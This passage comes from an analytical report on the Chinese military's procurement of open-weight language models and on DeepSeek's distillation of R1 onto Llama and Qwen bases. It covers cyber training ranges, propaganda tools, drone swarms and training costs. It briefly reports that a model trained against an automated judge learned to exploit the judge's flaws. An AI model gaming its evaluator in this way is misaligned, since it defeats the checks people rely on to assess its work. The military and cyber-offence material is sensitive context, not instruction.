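Some of the PLA's requests are for uses common in large civilian organisations. According to Prokerala, the PLA sought a local installation of DeepSeek or Qwen in a notice dated 2 July, to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions. In the October 2024 notice for GLM, it also sought a local installation, which it could adapt to its own office work.

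Another, broader document from May is a request for comments, in which a buyer consults suppliers about a possible purchase. It calls for four model families, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax, to work entirely on an internal military network without internet access. Staff would use them to develop software and to build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks. A request for comments is even further from a working system than a tender, but this one is the clearest sign that the PLA's interest now goes well beyond DeepSeek.

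These plans require a model whose weights can be stored on the military's closed network, because an online service can't be used there. The developer of a closed model could agree to install it on that network, but the PLA can install an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation and needs only a contractor who can set up the server.

The buyer evidently considered either model adequate for drafting medical records, since it asked for "DeepSeek or Qwen." If one company had kept its weights closed, the hospital project could have used the other's, so neither release alone sped the project up by much. A buyer who needs the best available reasoning might be less flexible.

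Chinese police seem to use DeepSeek for similarly modest work. Cheung and Lau describe ambitious plans to use it for video surveillance and predicting incidents, but they say most are still pilots and police mainly use the model to draft documents and do other basic tasks.

### Intelligence and translation

In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system that could translate several languages, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick suggest that such a system could help the military analyse large volumes of data. A model like DeepSeek's suits the language tasks well. But DeepSeek's main models at the time worked with text, so a supplier would probably have to add separate software for the flight paths and images, with the language model explaining the results to the user.

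The PLA wanted tools for open-source intelligence before DeepSeek was a serious option. The 2023–24 requests that Probasco and colleagues reviewed include systems for translating Ukrainian documents, translating English audio and video as it streams, and writing weekly and monthly reports on the information gathered. DeepSeek has given the PLA a better component for work it was already trying to automate. Haver found a Chinese defence contractor that claimed to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence, though contractors have an obvious reason to advertise military customers.

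The most detailed design for an intelligence model comes from NORINCO's Ordnance Science and Research Academy and is based on ChatGLM. The academy applied for a patent on 24 October 2024 and received it in May 2025. (Haver's summary dates the filing to December, but the patent record gives October.) The inventors would make nine datasets from published and secret intelligence and technical information about weapons. The datasets would cover subjects including intelligence reports, commanders' requirements and tactics.

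Some of the material in the nine datasets goes into a searchable store that staff update in real time, and the system adds relevant entries to the model's input when a user asks a question. The rest becomes a set of instructions and good answers, which military specialists check and engineers use to fine-tune ChatGLM. The inventors call for a parameter-efficient method, a category that includes LoRA. This division makes sense because fine-tuning teaches the model how to do an analyst's job, while the store supplies facts that change too quickly to retrain the model each time.

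The inventors also wrote prompt templates for different tasks, each giving the model a role, an instruction, context, input data and a description of the answer wanted. They say the system could help with every stage of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to judging whether the finished reports were accurate. Haver reports no trial of the system, and patent examiners do not test whether such a system gives good advice.

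The academy would still have to supply the secret material that the design depends on. Researchers at AMS, the PLA's leading research body, warned in November 2023 that there was too little suitable text for training models in defence science intelligence, partly because it was difficult to train on state secrets. Running an open model on the military's own machines makes such training less risky, but the military would still have to produce the data and persuade the bodies that hold it to share it.

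The Chinese military has also sought models for propaganda. One tender that McFaul and Bresnick read is for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. The earlier CSET sample includes a request for a language model to gather information about people online and analyse them as targets of influence. Language models can clearly write persuasive posts in many languages, but procurement notices cannot show whether such posts would change many minds in, say, Taiwan.

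### Cyber training ranges

In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province published a notice for a cyber range, a training environment where people practise attacking and defending computer systems. The notice called it the "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". McFaul and Bresnick report that the system had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a notice dated 10 July that specified DeepSeek for a military cyber range, and that notice also contains the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

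The two notices could be for the same project. A buyer may publish a second notice when the first attracts too few bidders or the requirements change, which would explain both the shared wording and the different dates. But two different units could also have copied a supplier's description of its product. Prokerala doesn't give the year of the July notice or the unit's name or location. Until someone compares the original notices, it is safer to count them as one project than as evidence that demand is spreading.

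The committees did not identify any live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. But a model that can plan realistic attacks on a training range can also plan them in live operations, and it would be surprising if a military cyber unit used a capable model only for exercises.

The committees also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited the Beijing headquarters of the developer Zhipu several times, most recently in August. The bureau's work is thought to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, that phrase usually means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for a firmer judgement. The committees did not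 say what the visitors discussed.

The visits are puzzling because a military unit can download Zhipu's models for free. It might want technical support, special training for a model, or early access to an unreleased one. Or the meetings might have had nothing to do with GLM's weights. If the PLA does need Zhipu's engineers, then open weights are only part of what it gets from the domestic industry, and a foreign military using the same download would lack that advantage.

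Zhipu's recent progress makes the contact more significant. The House committees' foreword says that in September 2026 an American frontier developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits without human help. It put the model at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Because the weights are open, the PLA could obtain a strong cyber model with or without a private channel to Zhipu.

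### Command support, weapons research and unmanned vehicles

In a January 2026 notice, the PLA asked for servers on which developers could work with both DeepSeek and Qwen, as part of an "intelligent command information system". The models could do almost anything in such a system, from summarising messages to recommending targets, so the notice shows an interest in command software but not how much authority a model would have. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes an earlier model, launched in 2023 for planning, allocating forces and analysing intelligence.

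Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered command-support system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that a conventional planning team would need 48 hours for the same job. Reuters could not verify this. At that speed, the system would assess about 208 scenarios a second, which leaves little time for a large language model to reason about each one. Ordinary simulation software probably did most of the assessment, perhaps with DeepSeek setting up the scenarios or summarising the results. The comparison with human planners is also doubtful, because it gives them about 17 seconds for each scenario, far too little to consider terrain and force deployments properly. The researchers may well have built a useful simulator, but the figures do not show how much DeepSeek added to it.

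In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States had banned from export to China in 2022. It planned to use DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B in research on electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, presumably how objects such as aircraft appear to radar and heat sensors. At 16 bits per parameter, the two models take up about 140 and 64 gigabytes of memory, so three H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, could hold both.

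The laboratory asked for sixteen chips, with a total of 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That is more than a few researchers would need just to ask the models questions, and much closer to what retraining requires. A common way of updating every weight uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. The laboratory may therefore have planned to fine-tune the models on its own sensor data, though it could also have wanted to serve many users at once. McFaul and Bresnick do not say whether it got the chips.

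The PLA also wants language models to coordinate machines. In one notice in CSET's collection, it seeks a DeepSeek-enabled command system for a cluster of unmanned vehicles. In 2025, Beihang University, known for its military aviation research, applied to patent a method that uses DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" targets, meaning other drones and light aircraft. These systems are more worrying than hospital software because a mistake could kill someone. Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons, but Reuters and CSET report nothing in either document about how an officer would supervise the machines.

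The name "DeepSeek" can refer to the full V3 and R1 models or to much smaller derivatives. The full models have 671 billion parameters each. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 335 gigabytes, far more than a small drone's computer can hold. A swarm designer can run the full model on a ground server and send orders by radio, but an enemy can jam the link. Or the designer can put a smaller derivative on each aircraft and accept weaker reasoning. DeepSeek's role in the P60 is also unclear. Steering a vehicle at 50 kilometres an hour requires quick, reliable reactions to sensor data, so conventional driving software probably does that while DeepSeek handles instructions or planning. Party officials promoted the vehicle as an early showcase and had little reason to explain which software did what.

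### Doubts within the PLA

PLA writers disagree about how useful these models are. In August 2024, before R1 existed, an article in the official *PLA Daily* compared large models to encyclopaedias because they can draw only on their training data, and argued that they could not replace up-to-date intelligence. According to Haver, AMS researchers had warned earlier that year that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems in command and control could have catastrophic consequences. The searchable store in the NORINCO patent is one way to give a model newer information. The risk in command and control is harder to address, because a model can still misread a current report.

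Some Chinese defence researchers have reservations about DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau cite researchers who found that response times fluctuated and that results were hard to reproduce on a network under stress. The same researchers said that tests had used too few examples to support firm conclusions. Experts from the PLA Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy noted that V3 reasoned less deeply than R1 and sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning weapons to targets too aggressively. Others worried that an adversary could study the open parts of the system and learn to manipulate it. Even institutions that support DeepSeek want military tests to confirm its claimed savings and speed first.

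Switching from Llama to a Chinese model removes one source of foreign bias, but Haver points out that a model trained to conform with Communist Party ideology could make intelligence analysis less objective. An analyst using DeepSeek to judge public opinion in Taiwan, for instance, might get the answer that Beijing prefers.

Some of the technical writing is wrong. According to Cheung and Lau, the artillery academy's experts consider R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and recommend the "more compact" V3. But the two models are the same size, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, which changed its weights but not their number. V3 does answer faster, because it doesn't write out a long chain of reasoning first, and someone may have confused speed with size. It is unclear whether the mistake began in the Chinese article or in the English summary.

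Another Chinese paper puts DeepSeek at about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and concludes that it can run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the authors could not have known the ratio, and a model can be much smaller than GPT-4 and still be far too big for a drone. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology claim that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy used in training by roughly 40% compared with GPT-4-class systems, which is also hard to verify without OpenAI's figures. V3 and R1 need the same amount of memory, which anyone who had tried to load them onto the same server would have noticed. So at least some of the PLA's literature on DeepSeek probably comes from people who have read about the models more than they have used them.

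## What happens when reasoning is distilled onto Llama and Qwen bases?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models trained on worked answers from its much larger reasoning model. Four were built on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama. All six became good at competition mathematics for their size, and the largest is almost certainly the "DeepSeek-70B" that a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025. The results help show how far a developer can improve an open base model with cheap further training, although the gains outside mathematics and programming were much less impressive.

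### How DeepSeek trained the teacher

DeepSeek described the work in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), includes the same distillation experiments in its supplement. The teacher model, R1, started from DeepSeek's own 671-billion-parameter V3-Base, so it contains no weights from Meta or Alibaba.

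DeepSeek first made a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program checks them, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code on test cases. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the "advantage" of that answer is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

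Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the correctness check. The method therefore needs a base model that already answers some hard questions correctly at least occasionally.

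R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on thousands of readable examples and applied reinforcement learning again. It then used the resulting intermediate model to write most of the student models' training data.

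### From 804,745 samples to six students

To build the training set, DeepSeek had the intermediate model answer each reasoning question several times and kept only the correct answers. It also removed answers that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples covering writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many of them from the data it had used for V3.

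The final set had 804,745 samples, including 395,285 on mathematics and 211,129 on programming, but only 10,124 on science and engineering. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 3,400 times as many.

Most of the reasoning in the samples came from the intermediate model, before R1 was finished, although DeepSeek describes the samples as R1's. DeepSeek used the same samples to train both R1 and the student models. The best student model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, close to the 74.0% scored by the intermediate model, which is apparently the one labelled "Dev2" in *DeepSeek-R1*.

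DeepSeek trained the student models with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Each base model learned to predict the next token of the worked answers, in two or three passes through the full set. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning at this stage, although it expected it to raise the scores substantially.

DeepSeek's cost table covers R1 but not the student models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, the 70-billion-parameter student would have needed roughly 2,500–3,800 GPU hours, or $5,000–7,500 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Making the teacher and the data cost far more. DeepSeek reports a total of 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000, for R1-Zero, R1 and the training samples, not including the cost of pretraining V3.

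### How the students scored

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, averaged over repeated attempts. MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems, most of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
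| Qwen-7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen-14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen-32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama-70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | closed model | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
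| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | closed model | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 |

DeepSeek's results table doesn't include the six starting models' scores before distillation, so it doesn't show exactly how much each one gained. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models that did not reason at length, are a rough guide to typical performance at the time. Even the smallest distilled model beat both on AIME.

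Outside tests support at least one of the AIME scores. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), what appears to be the Qwen-14B student averaged 70.0% on AIME 2024 over repeated runs, almost exactly DeepSeek's figure. Single runs ranged from 56.7% to 80.0%, so the result of one run could be very misleading. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per question, which removes most of that random variation. But AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models could easily disappear on another exam.

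### Qwen-32B against Llama-70B

The Llama-70B student did about as well as the Qwen-32B student, despite having more than twice as many parameters. Qwen led by 2.6 points on AIME, while Llama led by 0.2 points on MATH-500 and by 57.5% to 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Llama's only clear lead was 3.1 points on GPQA, perhaps because a larger model can store more scientific knowledge. Even the Qwen-14B student came within 0.3 points of Llama-70B on AIME.

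Llama therefore did little to speed up DeepSeek's work in this experiment. If Meta had never released Llama 3.3, DeepSeek could have offered Qwen-32B as its largest distilled model, which scored a few points lower on science questions but needs less than half the memory. This comparison takes Qwen2.5 as given and doesn't address whether Alibaba would have built an equally good model without earlier foreign releases.

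The smaller models are less useful for comparing the two families. Qwen-7B beat Llama-8B by 5.1 points on AIME and tied with it on GPQA, but Alibaba had already specialised that Qwen base for mathematics. Alibaba had also specialised the base of the 1.5-billion-parameter student for mathematics, and that training contributed to the student's win over GPT-4o on AIME, as did DeepSeek's samples.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

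DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason without a teacher model. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the same base as the Qwen-32B student, with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The model trained on more than 5 million of its own answers, 512 per step.

The self-taught model did much worse than the distilled one, scoring 47.0% on AIME 2024 against 72.6%, and 55.0% on GPQA against 62.1%. It was roughly level with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of that size, which scored 50.0% and 54.5%. Alibaba's base model therefore scored higher on both tests after training on DeepSeek's samples than Alibaba's own reasoning model did.

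This fits the way the two methods work. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce a good solution before training can make that solution more likely. In distillation, a student model can learn from full solutions to problems it would never have solved alone. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models failed for a related reason. As their answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves instead of reasoning better.

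Small models can still gain something from reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B this way, and it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The base model dates from August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it is unlikely to have learned this style of reasoning from transcripts on the web.

The Qwen-32B comparison fairly tests how to train an open base when a strong teacher already exists. It is a less fair test of the total computing required, because the student also benefited from the computing used to train the teacher. A country with good open bases but no teacher would be in the same position as the self-taught model, and would have to find a better training method or obtain another developer's outputs.

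### What each company supplied

All six students learned from the same samples, so most of the differences between them must come from their bases. Within the Qwen family, GPQA scores rose from 33.8% for the smallest student to 62.1% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Each student got its command of language and most of its knowledge from its base. DeepSeek's samples mainly trained it to work through a problem at length, check its steps and try another approach when one failed.

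DeepSeek supplied the reasoning ability, which was scarcer than the base models. Several organisations had published competent bases by late 2024, but hardly anyone had published a model that reasoned as well as R1. DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). If so, R1's reasoning came from DeepSeek's own training. But DeepSeek concedes that the web data used to train V3, R1's base model, contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

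Distillation also transferred capability from the stronger Chinese model, R1, to the weaker open ones. DeepSeek had finished R1 before it trained the distilled models, and Llama-70B did not improve R1. The distilled Llama models gave DeepSeek a cheaper product to offer and were small enough for some users who could not run the 671-billion-parameter R1.

DeepSeek released R1 under the very permissive MIT licence and explicitly allowed people to use it to train other models, so other developers no longer needed their own teacher model. A laboratory in any country could train Alibaba's or Meta's base model on R1's reasoning without paying for either.

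### Cheaper training on the same bases

Later researchers used far less data. For *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a team had R1 answer all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and trained a student model on those answers alone. The team argues that distillation can outperform reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. R1 was right 85.4% of the time, and the team kept its wrong answers in the training data. That makes sense if the student is mainly learning how to reason rather than memorising solutions.

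Even if every answer ran to 32,768 tokens, the maximum in DeepSeek's distillation runs, the 920 answers would total 30 million tokens, less than 1% of DeepSeek's set. By the rule of thumb used above, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for three passes would take about 12 GPU hours, or $24. A university department could afford the whole project, even though that figure excludes the trial runs, which would probably cost more than the final one, and running R1 to produce the answers.

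Other teams added reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek had left out, to DeepSeek's distilled models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce and extend R1, lists their results. Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview scored 79.7% on AIME 2024, practically equal to R1 and up from 72.6% for the distilled Qwen-32B model it was built on. DeepScaleR raised the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 28.9% to 43.1%. These bases could therefore still improve after distillation, and reinforcement learning works well as the next step.

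### The Llama inside "DeepSeek-70B"

DeepSeek named its largest distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and tags it as a Llama model in its public repository. According to the model card, which the hosting company DeepInfra reproduces in *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*, the model is derived from Llama3.3-70B-Instruct. The licence in Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024) gives that model's release date as 6 December 2024, about seven weeks before the R1 paper appeared.

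People often drop "Llama" from the model's name. The model catalogue APXML, for example, lists the model as *DeepSeek-R1 70B* and mentions the Llama base only in the description. A purchasing officer could easily write "DeepSeek-70B" without knowing that most of the model's training took place at Meta.

The 70-billion-parameter model that the PLA laboratory requested in May 2025 was almost certainly DeepSeek's distilled Llama model. This is an inference, because McFaul and Bresnick, who found the request, do not say which model the laboratory meant. Only one model in the R1 release has that size, and the full R1 is nearly ten times larger. The laboratory could have wanted another developer's derivative, or its staff could have written the wrong number, but neither seems likely. The "Qwen-32B" in the same request is harder to identify. It could be DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model or one of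 Alibaba's own models.

The evidence is clearer for a PLA hospital. The Independent reports that the general hospital of the Central Theatre Command said it had authorised the "embedded deployment" of "R1-70B" to suggest treatment plans to doctors, with all data kept on local servers. The only official R1 model of that size is the one distilled onto Llama. The hospital also announced a deployment, which is better evidence of use than a tender. A derivative of an American model has therefore very probably reached at least one Chinese military institution, though for medical work and under a Chinese company's name.

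Most other PLA purchases are too vague to classify. Cheung and Lau's review does not record which version of DeepSeek each unit wanted. The full V3 and R1 contain no Llama weights, and four of the six distilled models were built on Qwen, so counting all these tenders as military use of Llama would be a serious exaggeration.

Meta's ban on military use is less visible in the licensing of the distilled models. DeepSeek's repository lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama student under the MIT licence, which contains no such ban. The model card notes the original Llama licence, but someone who looks only at DeepSeek's licence file would not find Meta's terms. For the smaller Llama student, NVIDIA's documentation page, *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, lists Meta's licence alongside MIT and adds the notice "Built with Llama". Lawyers could argue about whether Meta's terms still bind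 someone who downloads a derivative from DeepSeek.

### The students beside the full-size models of 2026

By 2026 the distilled models had become minor ones. The hosting service SiliconFlow marks *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B* as deprecated, and APXML ranks it 171st overall. APXML is a weak source and may not have run its own test, since its GPQA score for the model matches the one DeepSeek published. But we would expect a low rank for a model of this age and size.

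The leading Chinese open models are now much larger than the distilled students. Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters and scored just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). DeepSeek's V4-Pro is about 23 times the size of the Llama-70B student. The House Homeland Security Committee cited the exploit-writing ability of Zhipu's September model when it concluded that Chinese models no longer trail the American frontier by a safe six months in cybersecurity. The programming contest scores that DeepSeek reported for its students fall far short of showing that they can write exploits.

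A military user might still choose a small distilled model because it runs on cheaper hardware, which could matter more than a high ranking for a task like drafting medical notes on a hospital server. But a state that wants frontier capability would gain much more from downloading a full-size 2026 model than from repeating DeepSeek's 2025 experiment on an old Llama model.

### Does a weak base plus good reasoning samples give general capability?

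Advocates of restrictions can cite these results as a reason to worry about weak open models, since a few thousand dollars of training made small base models strong at mathematics. The scores support that worry for mathematics and, to a lesser extent, programming, but they don't show that the same training makes a weak model generally capable.

The clearest counterexample is the smallest student model, which scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but only 33.8% on GPQA, where GPT-4o scored 49.9% and guessing among four options would give 25%. GPT-4o also solved nearly twice as many LiveCodeBench problems (32.9% to 16.9%). The pattern was milder for the Llama-70B student, which was 54 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AIME and level with it on GPQA.

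Comparing R1 with V3 suggests why, since DeepSeek built both from the same base model. R1's additional reasoning training raised the score on AIME 2024, a math competition, from V3's 39.2% to 79.8%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the score rose only from 24.9% to 30.1%, and on the Chinese version it fell from 68.0% to 63.7%. Reasoning can't supply a date or radar specification that the model never learned. Software engineering also improved only modestly, from 42.0% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming faults to fix. DeepSeek attributed this to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, so a later teacher model might have more software engineering ability to pass on.

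The students also look more fragile on newer tests. On AIME 2025, *Evaluation is All You Need* gives what appears to be the Qwen-14B student an average of about 51%, down from 70% on the 2024 exam. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) puts the Llama-8B student at about 34%, compared with the 50.4% that DeepSeek reported for 2024. R1 itself fell only from 79.8% to 75%. The 2025 exam may have been harder for small models. Some 2024 questions may also have leaked into the bases' pretraining text. DeepSeek filtered test questions out of its own data, but it could not filter the data that Alibaba and Meta had already used.

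The Llama-8B student's average fell further, from about 34% to 24%, when a problem came later in a conversation about several problems. Almost all of DeepSeek's training samples were single exchanges, and DeepSeek warned that this might limit R1 in longer conversations. An analyst who asks a model one question after another could run into the same weakness.

The starting models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, were also among the best open models of their size, and Llama 3.3 was only weeks old. DeepSeek did not try a base with much less pretraining, such as the original LLaMA-13B behind ChatBIT. Such a base would probably pick up the style of long reasoning, but it is hard to say how often its reasoning would be right. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what a rival could do with the kind of deliberately limited teaching model that Toh and Jain would leave open.

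Distilling reasoning works best where a program or a model can check the answers. DeepSeek could throw out wrong solutions because it had answer keys and test cases. For writing and other open-ended work, it found that a model trained to score well with an automated judge learned to exploit the judge's flaws. Intelligence assessments and campaign plans have no answer key, so a military that wanted to distil the ability to write them would need experts to grade the samples, or a teacher model whose output it already trusted.

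## How much do China's leading models owe to Llama and other foreign open releases?

In 2023, China's leading laboratories borrowed heavily from Llama's design but hardly used its weights. Alibaba's first Qwen models and Yi, from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, closely followed Llama's architecture, but both companies trained new weights on their own data. DeepSeek began similarly, then switched to a very different design in 2024.

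A developer can borrow another company's trained weights, model design or training knowledge. Training knowledge includes settings such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights), which the developer would otherwise have to find by expensive trial and error.

Some Chinese developers started from Meta's weights. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) lists Chinese Llama Alpaca 2, Chinese-LLaVA and LLaSM among Llama's derivatives. ChatBIT was also built on Llama. Such projects made sense because inexpensive further training could partly make up for Llama's weak Chinese. But they were modest, and none competed with the best models of the time.

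### The dispute over Yi

In November 2023, a user of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, asked 01.AI to rename two components of its Yi-34B model so that software written for Llama 2 could run it. Several media outlets took this as evidence that 01.AI had hidden its reliance on Meta's work. In February 2024, the New York Times wrote that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology and trained the system with new data, a description that sounds like fine-tuning.

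EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains its own open models, called this a misreading. Component names are only labels, and 01.AI had chosen different ones from Meta's. *Yi* (2024), 01.AI's technical report, discloses that the company based its code on Meta's implementation, then made changes such as a 64,000-token vocabulary and a more efficient form of attention in both model sizes. The company pretrained the models from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese.

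Yi-34B's dimensions support 01.AI's account. The model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, while the closest Llama models Meta had released used 6,656 and 8,192. Yi-34B's weight matrices therefore have different shapes from Meta's, so 01.AI could not simply have copied Meta's weights.

01.AI appears to have borrowed training knowledge, though. Yi-34B has 60 layers and a peak learning rate of 0.00015, the same as Meta's 33-billion-parameter LLaMA. The smaller Yi-6B matches LLaMA-7B in width, number of layers and learning rate. Some of this could be common practice, but 01.AI probably started from Meta's published settings and adjusted them.

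### What Qwen and DeepSeek took

Alibaba acknowledged adopting Llama's approach in *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which described Llama as widely regarded as the best open-source language model. Qwen's 7- and 14-billion-parameter models have the same width, number of layers and number of attention heads as LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. They were also trained with the same learning rate and batch size, 4 million tokens per training step. The larger Qwen model has about a billion more parameters than LLaMA-13B, mainly because its vocabulary is larger.

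The report's list of modifications makes Qwen look more original than it was. Llama already had rotary position encoding, RMSNorm normalisation and the SwiGLU activation function, all of which are on the list. They are changes to the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind almost all language models. The clearest departure from Llama is a small change, which adds a constant to part of the attention calculation.

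Alibaba also built Qwen's vocabulary by adding Chinese characters and words to one that OpenAI had published with its open-source tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Qwen benefited from this smaller release even though OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights closed.

Qwen-14B has nearly the same design as Llama 2 13B, but it scored 66.3 on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 55.0 for the Llama model. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the scores were 72.1 and 41.4. Alibaba ran these comparisons itself, but gaps this large are hard to explain by small changes in architecture. Alibaba trained Qwen-14B on 3 trillion tokens, 50% more than Meta used for Llama 2, and included far more Chinese text. The data and the amount of training probably account for most of the lead.

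In the January 2024 report on its first general language models, DeepSeek wrote that their layers largely followed Llama's design. It worked out the training settings for itself. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that its authors have since updated, describes how DeepSeek ran experiments at eight computing budgets, with ten combinations of model size and data at each. It then fitted formulas for the best batch size B and learning rate η, given the total computing C:

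B = 0.2920 × C^0.3271 and η = 0.3118 × C^(−0.1250).

With 100 times as much computing, the batch should therefore be about 4.5 times as large and the learning rate about 44% lower. A laboratory with such formulas can use small, cheap runs to plan a large one, so it no longer needs to copy another company's settings.

### The claim that most Chinese models were built on Llama

The claim that most Chinese language models were built on Llama seems to come from a slide presentation on the weaknesses of Chinese AI. Premier Li Qiang saw it in March 2024 when he visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a private non-profit institute. The South China Morning Post, drawing on a state television broadcast, reported that the presentation included a warning that this reliance on Llama showed "a serious lack of self-sufficiency".

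Accounts differ on who made the claim. Mendoza (2024), writing for the American news site Semafor, attributed it to BAAI's researchers. But the broadcaster had not named an author, and the slides carried the logo of Zhipu, which confirmed it was present. Zhipu was telling reporters that it had already built its own model with about 100 billion parameters. If Zhipu wrote the slides, it had a commercial reason to stress its rivals' dependence on Meta.

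The press reports gave no count of models to support the claim. More than 200 Chinese language models were on the market at the time, so "most" would mean over a hundred. That is plausible if the total includes fine-tuned derivatives, which a small company could make in a few days. Whether the claim holds for the leading laboratories depends on what "built on" means. Yi, Qwen and DeepSeek's first models all used a design close to Llama's, but none of them started from Llama's weights. Stanford HAI's more careful wording, "many" laboratories, fits the evidence better.

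Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 164 language-model architectures from China and elsewhere in Hugging Face's software library and found that 47 reuse at least one core block of Llama's code. In all, 80 reused blocks come from Llama and 13 from DeepSeek-V3, the next most common source. But around 2024 the library's maintainers began writing the code for new models by editing that of older ones, so the count partly reflects what was convenient for them. Türkoğlu also warns that the count measures shared code, not influence on design.

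### How DeepSeek moved away from Llama's design

DeepSeek made two large changes in V2, released in May 2024, and kept both in V3 that December.

The first was a mixture of experts. In the first three generations of Llama, every token passes through all the weights in every layer. V3 instead has 256 small networks, called experts, in each of 58 of its 61 layers, plus one that processes every token. For a token with internal representation u, a router gives each expert i the score

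sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ),

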